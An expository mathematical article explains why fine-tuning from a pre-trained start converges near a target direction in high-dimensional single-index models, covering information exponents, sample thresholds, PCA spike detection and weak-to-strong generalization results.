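# Why fine-tuning from a pre-trained start can converge near a target concept in high dimensions, and how wide the region of convergence is

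## The setting: a concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space

Developers train most large machine-learning models in two stages. During pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of unlabelled data, such as text from the web. During fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples to teach it a particular task, such as telling harmful answers from harmless ones. Both stages use gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on some of the data.

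The labelled set used in fine-tuning is often small compared with the number of parameters, and some of its labels may be wrong, so a great many parameter settings fit it about equally well. The starting position is one explanation for why gradient descent can still end near the concept the labellers had in mind. In several mathematical models of fine-tuning, a concept is a direction in a space of very many dimensions, and training that starts within some fixed angle of that direction ends close to it. Almost every random start is at nearly a right angle to the direction, and training from there makes no progress unless it gets far more data. Pre-training helps because it can supply a closer start.

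The puzzle matters for overseeing AI systems that are more capable than the people who check them, because those people can offer only fallible labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imitated that situation by fine-tuning strong pre-trained models on the labels of weaker ones. The strong models consistently became more accurate than their supervisors, but fell well short of the accuracy they would have reached with correct labels.

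*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of that effect. Its model has few parts, most of them from high-dimensional statistics, and building it takes little more than school mathematics.

### Directions, overlaps and labels

The setting is a space of *d* dimensions, with *d* in the thousands or more. A unit vector is an arrow of length 1 from the origin. Each unit vector represents a direction, and the tips of all unit vectors form the unit sphere. The inner product, or overlap, of two unit vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. It equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they coincide, 0.5 at 60 degrees, and 0 at a right angle. If the overlap is *m*, the squared straight-line distance between the tips is 2 − 2*m*.

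The main difference between high-dimensional space and everyday space is that two random unit vectors are usually almost perpendicular in high dimensions. Their overlap is roughly 1/√*d*, where *d* is the dimension. With *d* = 10,000, the overlap is 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees, and the angle gets closer to 90 as the dimension grows.

A unit vector **v\***, the target direction, represents the concept. Projecting an input vector **x** onto this direction gives a single number *z* = **v\***·**x**, and the input's correct label is *f*(*z*), where *f* is a fixed function. Statisticians call this a single-index model and *f* its link function. It is the simplest kind of multi-index model, a family that *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) traces back through decades of statistics and that theorists now use to study how neural networks discover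 useful features. The learner has its own unit vector **w** and predicts *f*(**w**·**x**). It already has the right *f*, so it only needs to learn the direction.

### Why a direction?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store concepts as directions. A network turns each input into a long list of internal numbers, called activations, and researchers noticed early on that simple arithmetic on such lists reflects meaning. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction encoded gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects similar findings for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the latitude and longitude of places. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) shows that, in a simplified model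 of next-word prediction, the training objective and the tendencies of gradient descent together favour linear representations of concepts.

The hypothesis is false as a universal claim. The same survey lists counterexamples: some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and others represent numbers along a spiral when adding. Whether a concept appears linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout of whether a square holds a black or a white piece was right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When researchers instead tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset.

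Measuring an angle also requires a particular inner product, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a network does not always come with one. For example, one can stretch the space of "query" vectors inside an attention layer and compensate in the matching "key" vectors. This changes the angles among the queries without changing any of the network's outputs. The single-index model avoids this ambiguity because the theorist fixes the inner product at the outset. Treating a concept as a direction is therefore a modelling choice, reasonable for many concepts, and an angle computed in the single-index model does not necessarily correspond to an angle inside a real network.

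### One example at a time

The learner's error on an example with label *y* is the squared loss, ½(*f*(**w**·**x**) − *y*)². Its average over all possible inputs is the population loss, which a learner with finite data can only estimate.

For a function of one variable, the derivative gives the slope. A function of many variables has one slope per coordinate, and the vector that collects them is the gradient. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient for a single example is

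(*f*(**w**·**x**) − *y*) · *f* ′(**w**·**x**) · **x**.

The training procedure is online stochastic gradient descent, which Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) analysed for a broad class of problems in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. Each step draws a fresh example, computes this gradient, subtracts a small multiple of it from **w**, and rescales the result to length 1 to return it to the sphere. Each example is used only once, so the number of steps equals the number of samples *N*. The natural measure of the amount of data is the number of samples per dimension, α = *N*/*d*. Yao and colleagues hold α fixed as *d* grows and shrink the step size in proportion to 1/*d*.

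The last factor in the formula shows why high dimensions make this hard. Every step moves **w** along the input **x**. A typical input has length about √*d*, but its component along **v\*** is only about 1, so nearly all of each step is perpendicular to **v\***. Progress depends on the perpendicular parts cancelling over many steps while the small parts along **v\*** add up.

### The information exponent

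The size of the useful part depends on the link function and on how far **w** has already turned towards the target. We can work it out using the Hermite polynomials. The first few, after the constant 1, are *z*, *z*² − 1 and *z*³ − 3*z*. If *z* follows the standard bell curve, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. For example, the product of *z* and *z*³ − 3*z* is *z*⁴ − 3*z*², and its average is zero because *z*⁴ and 3*z*² both average 3. Any reasonable link function is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, much as a musical tone is a sum of pure frequencies.

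Bruna and Hsu explain that if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, the population loss depends on **w** only through its overlap *m* with the target. The loss is therefore a function of one variable, even when **w** has thousands of dimensions. The degree-*k* component of the link function contributes a term proportional to 1 − *m*ᵏ.

The information exponent *k* is the degree of the lowest non-constant component present. The table shows the three basic cases, with each polynomial scaled to variance 1. The slopes are the rates at which the loss falls as the overlap rises.

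| Link function | *k* | Population loss | Slope at *m* = 0.01 | Slope at *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 1 | 1 − *m* | 1 | 1 |
| *z*² − 1 | 2 | 1 − *m*² | 0.02 | 1 |
| *z*³ − 3*z* | 3 | 1 − *m*³ | 0.0003 | 0.75 |

At an overlap of 0.5, the three concepts are about equally easy to improve on. At 0.01, the typical random start in 10,000 dimensions, the signal for the cubic is more than three thousand times weaker than the signal for *z*. Small changes to the link function can move a problem to a different row. Ben Arous and colleagues observe that plain *z*³ has exponent 1, because it equals (*z*³ − 3*z*) + 3*z* and so contains a linear part. Removing the 3*z* leaves *z*³ − 3*z*, which has exponent 3.

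Yao and colleagues assume an exponent of at least 3 as a stand-in for hard skills such as complex reasoning. This is only an analogy, since the model includes no measurement of a reasoning task's exponent. They also require the first three derivatives of *f* to be bounded, which the polynomials in the table do not satisfy. Common activation functions such as softplus have bounded derivatives but contain a linear part, so they fail the exponent condition. A function like sin *z* − 0.607*z* satisfies both conditions for standard Gaussian *z*, so the assumptions are at least consistent.

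A high exponent also reflects the training method as much as the concept. For the cubic, *z*³ − 3*z* − 2 = (*z* − 2)(*z* + 1)², so a label above 2 guarantees that *z* is above 2. A learner that kept only the examples with such labels, around 2 per cent of them, and averaged their inputs would get a vector pointing along **v\***. Replacing each label with "above 2" or "not above 2" cuts the exponent from 3 to 1. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) defines the generative exponent as the lowest exponent that any such relabelling can reach. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes link functions whose generative exponent is above 2 as extremely fine-tuned. The difficulty on which the rest of the theory depends therefore arises mostly for gradient descent on the squared loss with each example used once.

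### Inputs with a spike

If the inputs look the same in every direction, unlabelled data contain no information about where the target lies, and pre-training on them would be useless. Yao and colleagues therefore use Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in every direction except one, the spike **v**, along which the variance is 1 + λ, where λ is the signal strength. Anyone with enough unlabelled inputs can find the spike by looking for the direction in which the inputs vary most.

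Finding the spike helps only if it is related to the task. The overlap between the spike and the target direction, ρ, is called task alignment. If ρ = 1, the spike is the target, and pre-training could in principle find the concept without any labels, whereas if ρ = 0, the spike is irrelevant to the labels. The variance of the inputs along **v\*** is 1 + λρ². For λ = 3 and ρ = 0.8, this is 2.92, compared with 4 along the spike and 1 in a direction orthogonal to it.

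This choice is motivated by real language models, whose activations also vary far more along a few directions than along the rest. A single spike greatly simplifies that pattern, but it had already proved useful for studying how the structure of inputs affects learning. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023) shows that the number of samples a network needs depends on both the size of the spike and its alignment with the target.

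The spike complicates the results in the table. The population loss now depends on the overlap of **w** with both the target and the spike. The information exponent also changes, because it is defined using the actual distribution of *z*, whose variance is no longer 1. When the spike is aligned with the target, *z*³ − 3*z* has a linear component, and the cubic with exponent 3 is instead *z*³ − 3(1 + λρ²)*z*.

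### Curvature, and three meanings of "basin"

A learner uses the slope to find which way is down. Curvature, the second derivative, measures how fast the slope changes. A function is convex where its curvature is nowhere negative, like the inside of a bowl, and strongly convex where the curvature is at least some positive number μ in every direction. The textbook *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) uses an equivalent definition, in which a function is strongly convex if it is still convex after subtracting the bowl (μ/2)‖**w**‖².

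If the loss is strongly convex, with curvature at least μ, then its slope at distance *r* from the minimum is at least μ*r*, so the gradient pulls a learner back more strongly the further away it is. With noisy gradients and a fixed step size, the pull and the noise eventually balance. For that reason, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of the best value.

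Writers often say that pre-training puts a model in the right "basin". The word has at least three meanings, and we can distinguish them using the cubic link function with spike-free inputs. In this case, the loss at an angle θ from the target is 1 − cos³θ.

The first meaning is the region where the loss is convex. The second derivative of 1 − cos³θ is positive only up to about 35 degrees from the target. Beyond that, the loss is concave but still slopes down towards **v\***.

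The region of convergence can also mean the set of starting points from which exact gradient flow reaches the target. Gradient flow is an idealised version of training that takes infinitely small steps and uses the population gradient instead of noisy samples. For the cubic, this set is every point on the sphere less than 90 degrees from the target, since the loss falls all the way from the equator to **v\***. Ben Arous and colleagues assume this property throughout their theorems. From the other half of the sphere, gradient flow moves towards the equator and stalls there.

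For fine-tuning, the relevant basin of attraction is a third region, the set of starting points from which a particular noisy procedure, with a given step size and a limited number of samples, gets close to the target. Its size depends on the number of samples, and its edge is blurred because two runs from the same point can end differently. It may not match either of the other regions. Ben Arous and colleagues ran the cubic in 3,000 dimensions from an overlap of 0.5, which is 60 degrees from the target and well outside the convex region. With 500 samples per dimension, all four runs they plotted converged quickly.

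Proofs usually guarantee convergence only from a smaller region still. Yao and colleagues show that within a cap around **v\***, the average gradient under correct labels pulls towards the target with a strength proportional to the distance. This condition is weaker than convexity because it concerns only the slope towards one point. The cap is a certified region containing every **w** whose overlap with the target is at least a threshold τ, or equivalently whose distance from it is at most ζ, where τ = 1 − ζ²/2. A start outside the cap may still succeed, but the proof does not guarantee it.

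Exact gradient flow and noisy training differ most when they start from a random direction. Half of all random directions lie on the target's side of the equator, so exact gradient flow would eventually carry them to **v\***. Noisy training from the same points makes almost no progress if the information exponent is 3 or more and the number of samples is only proportional to the dimension.

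## Why a random starting direction fails when data are limited

A random direction is the natural starting point for **w** when nothing is known about the target. Dividing a vector of *d* independent draws from the standard bell curve by its length gives such a direction. This procedure favours no direction, so the overlap of **w** with **v\*** has the same distribution as any single coordinate of **w**. The squares of the *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d*, and the overlap is typically about 1/√*d* in size.

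In 100 dimensions, a typical random start has an overlap of 0.1 and lies 84.3 degrees from the target (or from its opposite). The overlap falls to 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions and to 0.001 in a million, where the angle is 89.94 degrees. Trying more random starts does not help much, because in 10,000 dimensions only about one in 3.5 million has an overlap above 0.05, and the chance of an overlap above 0.5 is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰.

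Half of all random starts also have a negative overlap with **v\***. This makes no difference if the link function is even, because **v\*** and −**v\*** produce the same labels. But if the information exponent *k* is odd, training from a negative overlap stalls at the equator. Ben Arous and colleagues assume a positive initial overlap, so their results apply only to the other half of random starts.

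### Signal against noise

Suppose the inputs have no spike and the step size is δ/*d* for some number δ. Near the equator, the average gradient raises the overlap *m* by about (δ/*d*)·*m*ᵏ⁻¹ per step, ignoring constants, because *m*ᵏ⁻¹ is the slope of the loss there. Each example's gradient also has a random part, which moves *m* up or down by about δ/*d* however small *m* is.

For *k* = 3 and *m* = 0.01, each step has an average pull of 0.0001 and a random part of about 1, both in units of δ/*d*. The total pull grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random parts partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 100,000 steps, which is ten samples per dimension, the pull totals 10 units and the random part about 300. The two totals become equal only after about 100 million steps, which is *d*². For *k* = 1, the pull is about 1 unit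 per step at any overlap, so its total exceeds the random part almost immediately.

Training struggles here because the loss is nearly flat around a random start, and it would struggle even if the loss had no bad local minima. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) compares training in this regime to a random walk. Each step adds a multiple of a fresh input to the weights. If those multiples were constant, the sum would have no preferred direction, and its overlap with the target would stay near 1/√*d* however long training ran. In practice the multiples depend on the inputs and the current weights, but Barzilai and Shamir prove that the overlap still stays that small for roughly *d*ᵏ⁻¹ samples. Their proof assumes bounded labels and a loss that depends only on the product of prediction and label. It covers two-layer networks and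 ordinary gradient descent that never rescales the weights, so the failure does not depend on keeping **w** on a sphere.

### How many samples a random start needs

Ben Arous and colleagues prove nearly exact thresholds for one-pass training, which uses each example only once. The last column leaves out constants.

| *k* | Samples needed from a random start | For *d* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | order *d* | 10,000 |
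| 2 | order *d* log *d* | 92,000 |
| 3 | order *d*² | 100 million |
| 4 | order *d*³ | 1 trillion |

For *k* ≥ 3, the threshold is of order *d*ᵏ⁻¹, and about (log *d*)² times that many samples is enough to guarantee success. With far fewer samples than the threshold, the highest overlap reached during the run tends to zero as *d* grows, so stopping early does not help. For *k* ≥ 3, this negative result requires small steps, with δ at most about 1/√α, where α is the number of samples per dimension. If δ can be any constant, the argument still rules out success with fewer than about √(*d*ᵏ) samples.

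The pattern in the table comes from how the pull changes with the overlap. For *k* = 2, the pull is proportional to *m*, so the overlap grows exponentially. Each doubling takes order *d* samples, and going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes between five and six doublings. For *k* = 3, the pull is proportional to *m*², so the relative growth rate is tiny at the start, and the first doubling takes the most samples.

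Training therefore has a long search phase, in which the overlap climbs to a fixed value such as 0.1, and a short descent phase, in which it rises from there to nearly 1. Descent takes only order *d* samples for every link function that Ben Arous and colleagues consider. For *k* = 3 in 10,000 dimensions, descent uses roughly one ten-thousandth of the data. In their simulation of the cubic link in 3,000 dimensions, they gave random starts 30,000 samples per dimension, or 90 million in all, and the search used almost all of them. These runs varied greatly during the search, whereas runs from an overlap of 0.5 all stayed close to the path that the average gradient predicts.

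### What a better start saves

A heuristic calculation that ignores constants and the random part of each step shows roughly how much a closer start shortens the search. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) reason similarly in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*.

Larger steps bring faster progress, but they also have a cost. Each step is nearly perpendicular to **w**, so it makes **w** slightly longer, and rescaling to length 1 then shrinks every component, including the one along **v\***. The squared length of a step is about δ²/*d*, so the rescaling lowers *m* by about δ²*m*/(2*d*). For the pull of (δ/*d*)·*m*ᵏ⁻¹ to outweigh this loss, δ can be at most about *m*ᵏ⁻². With steps of that size, the overlap gains about *m*²ᵏ⁻³/*d* per step. Doubling the overlap means gaining another *m*, which takes about

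*N* ≈ *d* · *m*⁻²⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾

steps, and therefore samples. For *k* = 3 each further doubling needs only a quarter as many samples as the one before, so the first doubling determines the order of the total.

The formula agrees with the known thresholds at both ends. A random start has *m* = 1/√*d*, which gives *d* · *d*ᵏ⁻² = *d*ᵏ⁻¹. If *m* is a constant, the power of *m* is also a constant, and the cost is of order *d*. (Damian and colleagues print the exponent as −2(*k* − 1), which would give *d*ᵏ for a random start. This seems to be a slip, since solving their own equation gives −2(*k* − 2) and the *d*ᵏ⁻¹ that they report.)

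In 10,000 dimensions, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Starting overlap | Angle to target | Samples for *k* = 3 | Samples per dimension | Samples for *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.4° | 100 million | 10,000 | 1 trillion |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 1 million | 100 | 100 million |
| 0.5 | 60° | 40,000 | 4 | 160,000 |

Reducing the starting angle by only five degrees, from 89.4 to 84.3, cuts the number of samples needed for *k* = 3 by a factor of 100. The ratios are more reliable than the individual numbers, because the formula leaves out constants. For an overlap of 0.5, for instance, the formula gives 4 samples per dimension, but Ben Arous and colleagues used 500 in their runs.

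For spike-free inputs, the number of samples needed falls smoothly as the overlap rises, with no particular angle at which training suddenly starts to work. A good start differs from a random one in how this number grows with the dimension *d*. From any fixed overlap, it grows in proportion to *d*, although the constant may be large. For *k* = 3, an overlap of 0.01 requires about 10,000 samples per dimension, however large *d* is.

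Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen (2025) prove part of this in *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models*. For spike-free inputs and any starting overlap between 1/√*d* and a constant, they show that about (log *d*)² times as many samples as the formula gives are enough. They do not show that fewer samples would fail.

### Failure with spiked inputs

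For pre-training, the case that matters most is the one with a spike. Jones-McCormick and colleagues prove that random starts fail there too. Their theorem covers one-pass training on correct labels, with or without random noise, from a uniformly random start. It makes these assumptions:

- The first and second derivatives of the link function *f* both average zero over a standard Gaussian, which means that the information exponent is at least 3.
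- The second derivative of *f*² has a positive average.
- The number of samples per dimension, α, is much smaller than *d*.
- The step size is small enough that αδ² stays bounded as *d* grows.

The overlap with the target at the end of training then tends to zero as *d* grows, so success takes at least order *d*² samples. All Hermite polynomials of degree 3 or more meet the conditions on *f*. The bound matches the spike-free threshold for *k* = 3 and is weaker for larger *k*.

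The condition on *f*² concerns an effect that occurs only when there is a spike. The squared loss includes the average of *f*(**w**·**x**)², the squared size of the predictions. Turning **w** towards the spike increases the variance of **w**·**x**, and by the condition this makes the predictions larger on average. Near the equator, the predictions are almost unrelated to the labels, so making them larger only adds to the error. Gradient descent therefore turns **w** away from the spike, even if the spike is close to the target.

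The effect is most striking when the spike and the target coincide. Jones-McCormick and colleagues show that training then loses its initial alignment if the starting overlap is below some fixed value *r* that does not depend on the dimension. More data do not help, at least for step sizes in the range they consider. The formula for the value of a better start therefore does not apply to spiked inputs, where a fixed overlap may still be too small. Yet the same problem can be easy from a pre-trained start, because the spike is the target direction.

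Yao and colleagues adapt the failure theorem to their model of fine-tuning. They keep the number of samples per dimension fixed, train on correct labels from a random start, and conclude that in the limit the expected squared distance between **w** and **v\*** stays where it started, at about 2, the value for perpendicular unit vectors. A strong model trained from scratch, even on perfect labels, is therefore less accurate than a weak supervisor whose overlap with the target is positive and does not shrink with *d*.

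Their version does not follow directly from the original theorem. Yao and colleagues average the derivatives of *f* over the actual distribution of *z*, whose variance is 1 + λρ², instead of over a standard Gaussian, and they omit the condition on *f*². Their conclusion still seems right, for a heuristic reason. Under their assumptions, the average pull vanishes at the equator, so near the equator it is at most proportional to the overlaps with the target and the spike. Over α*d* steps of size δ/*d*, such a pull can multiply the overlaps only by a constant. The accumulated noise is also of order 1/√*d*, so the overlaps still tend to zero.

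That argument also works for *k* = 2, so when the amount of data is strictly proportional to the dimension, random starts fail in the limit even for moderately easy links. The assumption that *k* is at least 3 affects only how far the data fall short. For *k* = 2, they fall short by a factor of log *d*, which is only about 9 in 10,000 dimensions, whereas for *k* = 3 the factor is *d*.

### Ways to learn from scratch

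One-pass gradient descent from a random start fails on hard links when data are limited. Without a spike, it succeeds once it has somewhat more than *d*ᵏ⁻¹ samples, and other procedures need far fewer. Yao and colleagues' statement that tasks with an exponent of at least 3 "cannot be learned from scratch" is therefore too strong.

Smoothing the loss reduces the number of samples needed from about *d*ᵏ⁻¹ to about √(*d*ᵏ), or from 100 million to 1 million for *k* = 3 in 10,000 dimensions. Damian and colleagues replace the loss at **w** with its average over points in random directions around **w**, and otherwise run ordinary one-pass training. At the best setting, these points are about 84 degrees from **w** in 10,000 dimensions. While the overlap between **w** and the target is small, averaging reduces the noise more than the signal. Lower bounds suggest that efficient methods can't succeed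 with substantially fewer samples if they use the labels only by multiplying them with functions of the inputs and averaging.

Transforming the labels removes that restriction. For the cubic link, cubing each label *y* works as well as the earlier "above 2" relabelling. The average of *y*·*z* is zero, but the average of *y*³·*z* is 324, so the exponent drops from 3 to 1. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that the generative exponent is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others.

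*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* shows that, within two broad classes of efficient algorithms, the number of samples needed is *d* raised to half the generative exponent, or order *d* if that is larger. It also shows that a brute-force search over all directions always succeeds with order *d* samples, but this search would take far too long to run. That many samples therefore contain enough information to identify the target, and the difficulty is finding the direction efficiently. Some smooth link functions have a high generative exponent and remain hard for both classes of algorithms.

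The assumptions of Yao and colleagues also allow other links. With spike-free inputs, the earlier example sin *z* − 0.607*z* exceeds 0.24 only if *z* is below about −1.9, which happens for roughly one input in 40. A learner could pick out those inputs, average them and reverse the sign. With seven samples per dimension, the resulting direction would typically be about 45 degrees from the target. The learner would not need pre-training or a lucky start to do this, and could continue from there with gradient descent.

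Gradient descent can also transform the labels by itself if it sees the same example twice. The first step adds a label-dependent multiple of the input to **w**. When gradient descent uses that input again, **w**·**x** has shifted by an amount that depends on the label, so the new gradient contains higher powers of the label. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, tested this on the cubic link in 5,000 dimensions, with batches of three samples per dimension. Two steps on the same batch gave a clearly non-zero overlap, while training on a fresh batch at each step learned nothing. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, which is even, both methods failed, as their theory predicts for any fixed number of steps.

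*Repetita Iuvant* (2024) proves a similar separation for training on single examples. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows that a two-layer network trained with reused batches can learn any polynomial link from about *d* samples, up to logarithmic factors. Its proof relies on a particular schedule for reusing the data and on training the layers separately.

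The table compares these methods for the cubic link, with a random start and spike-free inputs, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Samples needed | For *d* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass gradient descent | *d*² | 100 million |
| One-pass gradient descent on a smoothed loss | √(*d*³) | 1 million |
| Transformed labels, or suitably reused batches | *d* | 10,000 |

Reusing data brings this gain only if the step size is large enough, as Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) show in *From Information to Generative Exponent*. The shift in **w**·**x** between two visits to an example is proportional to the first step. If that step is too small, the higher powers of the label are negligible and training needs about as much data as one-pass training does. Tsiolis and colleagues also point out that the best proven guarantees for gradient flow on a full data set, which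 reuses every example continually, still depend on the information exponent. Dandi and colleagues expect such training to avoid this dependence, but their proof covers only large, discrete steps.

More recent results on full-batch training, which uses the whole data set at every step, are also mixed. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies links with *k* = 2, where full-batch training could reduce the number of samples needed by only a factor of log *d*. For the plain quadratic *z*², full-batch gradient flow on the product of predictions and labels gives no reduction. If the quadratic is cut off at large values, order *d* samples are enough, while one-pass training still needs order *d* log *d*. For a class of two-layer networks, *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) derives the number of samples per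 dimension at which gradient descent begins to learn the hidden directions.

These methods have drawbacks. In *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025) achieve the lowest sample count with one method and the shortest running time with another, and argue that in general no single method may achieve both. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* shows that heavy label noise can make a problem hard for efficient algorithms even when its generative exponent is low. Label transformations and reused batches also find the initial direction from labelled examples, which are usually scarce in fine-tuning. Pre-training can find that direction from unlabelled inputs if the spike is close enough to the target.

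## How pre-training supplies the starting alignment

Yao et al. and Jones-McCormick et al. both model pre-training as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Here, PCA takes unlabelled inputs and returns one unit vector, which becomes the starting value of **w** for fine-tuning.

### From unlabelled inputs to a direction

The sample variance along a unit vector **u** is the average squared projection of the inputs onto **u**. PCA returns the direction where this variance is largest. That direction is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the top eigenvalue. We can find this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and rescaling the result to length 1.

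With unlimited data, PCA would return either the spike **v** or −**v**, because the true variance is 1 + λ along both and smaller in every other direction. Yao and colleagues choose the sign that gives the lower loss on the weak supervisor's labels. This choice needs only a handful of labelled examples, and the number doesn't grow with the dimension.

They argue that this rule finds the right sign because the supervisor has a positive overlap with the target, but a positive overlap alone does not guarantee this. For the cubic link *z*³ − 3*z*, the rule picks the sign that points towards the supervisor. If the spike and the supervisor are each 60 degrees from **v\*** but on opposite sides, they are 120 degrees from each other, and the rule picks the wrong sign. The rule works if the supervisor's error is unrelated to the spike, because the overlap between supervisor and spike is then roughly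 the product of their overlaps with **v\***, which is positive. It also works whenever the two angles sum to less than 90 degrees.

### The detection threshold

From here on, α is the number of *unlabelled* samples per dimension, unless stated otherwise. Yao and colleagues use the same α for pre-training and fine-tuning, while Jones-McCormick and colleagues allow a different value for each, which is more realistic because unlabelled data are usually far more plentiful than labelled data.

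With limited data, PCA can pick out a direction whose high variance is due to chance. Suppose there is no spike, so the true variance is 1 in every direction. With α samples per dimension, the largest sample variance is about (1 + 1/√α)², which is 4 when α = 1. It exceeds 1 because, among so many directions, the sampled inputs happen to be more spread out along some than others.

A weak spike gets lost among these chance directions. In the limit of high dimension, PCA detects the spike only if

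λ > 1/√α.

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. As the dimension grows, the overlap between the top eigenvector and the spike tends to zero if the spike's strength is below the threshold, and to a positive constant if it is above. The threshold is 1 with one sample per dimension, 0.14 with 50 and 0.01 with 10,000, so detecting a spike half as strong takes four times as much data.

Above the threshold, the largest sample variance is about (1 + λ)(1 + 1/(αλ)). For λ = 3 and α = 1 this is 5.3, while the true variance along the spike is 4. The sample variance is larger because PCA picks a direction tilted away from **v**, towards directions in which the sample happens to be spread out. *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* (Paul, 2007) shows that the top eigenvalue's fluctuations around its limit follow a bell curve.

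### How close the estimate comes to the spike

The tilt limits how well PCA can do. Writing β for the overlap between its estimate and the spike, the standard formula is

β² = (αλ² − 1) / (αλ² + λ).

At the threshold αλ² equals 1 and β is zero. As α grows, β approaches 1.

Yao and colleagues and Jones-McCormick and colleagues print a different denominator, αλ² + 1. The two versions agree at λ = 1 but diverge for strong spikes. For λ = 15 and α = 1, the estimate is 15 degrees from the spike under the standard formula and 5 degrees under the printed one.

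A short argument rules out the smaller angle. Multiplying the true spike **v** by the sample covariance matrix gives a vector at least as close to **v** as PCA's estimate is, because the multiplication moves **v** only part of the way towards the top eigenvector. The new vector has a component of about 1 + λ along **v**, and its perpendicular part has a squared length of about (1 + λ)/α. The tangent of its angle to **v** is therefore 1/√(α(1 + λ)). In this example the tangent is 1/4, so PCA's estimate is at least 14 degrees from **v**. For very strong spikes, *Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* (2015) derives a limit that also agrees with the standard formula, with β close to 1/√(1 + 1/(αλ)).

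The error has little effect. Jones-McCormick and colleagues let α grow without bound, and both versions then tend to 1. In Yao and colleagues' paper, the error changes the exact conditions on λ and ρ, but a detectable spike still gives an overlap that doesn't shrink as the dimension grows.

### From the spike to the target

PCA never sees a label, so its sampling error has no systematic relation to the target. The error points in a random direction perpendicular to the spike, and in high dimensions such a direction is almost perpendicular to **v\*** as well. The starting overlap with the target is therefore simply the product

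*m*₀ = ρβ.

The table applies the standard formula to a few cases.

| Signal strength λ | Samples per dimension α | Task alignment ρ | Overlap with spike β | Starting overlap *m*₀ | Angle to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 0.2 | 50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 48° |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 49° |
| 3 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 37° |
| 15 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 60° |
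| 15 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 84° |

In the top row, the spike is the target, but PCA learns nothing because the spike is too weak to detect. In the middle rows, going from 1 to 100 samples per dimension reduces the starting angle to the target from 49 to 37 degrees. More data cannot reduce it below 36.9 degrees, because that is the angle between the spike and the target. In the bottom row, PCA finds the spike almost perfectly, but the spike points in the wrong direction.

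For their convergence proof, Yao and colleagues need the start to lie inside the certified region, which means that ρβ must exceed τ. If ρ is no larger than τ, unlabelled data can't help, however many there are. If ρ is larger, write *t* = τ/ρ. Solving the formula for α gives the amount of data needed:

α > (1 + *t*²λ) / (λ²(1 − *t*²)).

For τ = 0.5, ρ = 0.8 and λ = 1, this is only 2.3 samples per dimension. A narrow certified region requires far more samples. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, with λ = 0.05, the region reaches about 6 degrees from the target. Even if the spike is exactly the target, PCA needs about 37,000 samples per dimension to land inside. In 4,000 dimensions that is 150 million inputs, which is not much for language-model pre-training. The condition on ρ is harder to meet, because the direction of greatest variance would have to lie within 6 degrees of the concept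 the labellers have in mind.

### Simulations that vary λ and ρ

Yao and colleagues simulated the whole procedure for the cubic link in 200 dimensions. PCA used 10,000 unlabelled inputs, or 50 per dimension. The weak supervisor had an overlap of 0.5 with the target, and so was at distance 1 from it. They fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels and then measured the distance between **w** and **v\***.

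The final distance stayed high while the spike strength λ was small and fell steeply once λ was large enough, except at ρ = 0.1, where the student failed at every spike strength tested. When λ was at least 1, the distance fell smoothly as ρ rose. At λ = 0.05, it stayed near 1.41 for every ρ, including ρ = 1. This is about √2, the distance between perpendicular unit vectors. The theory predicts this result, because λ = 0.05 is below the detection threshold of 0.14 for 50 samples per dimension.

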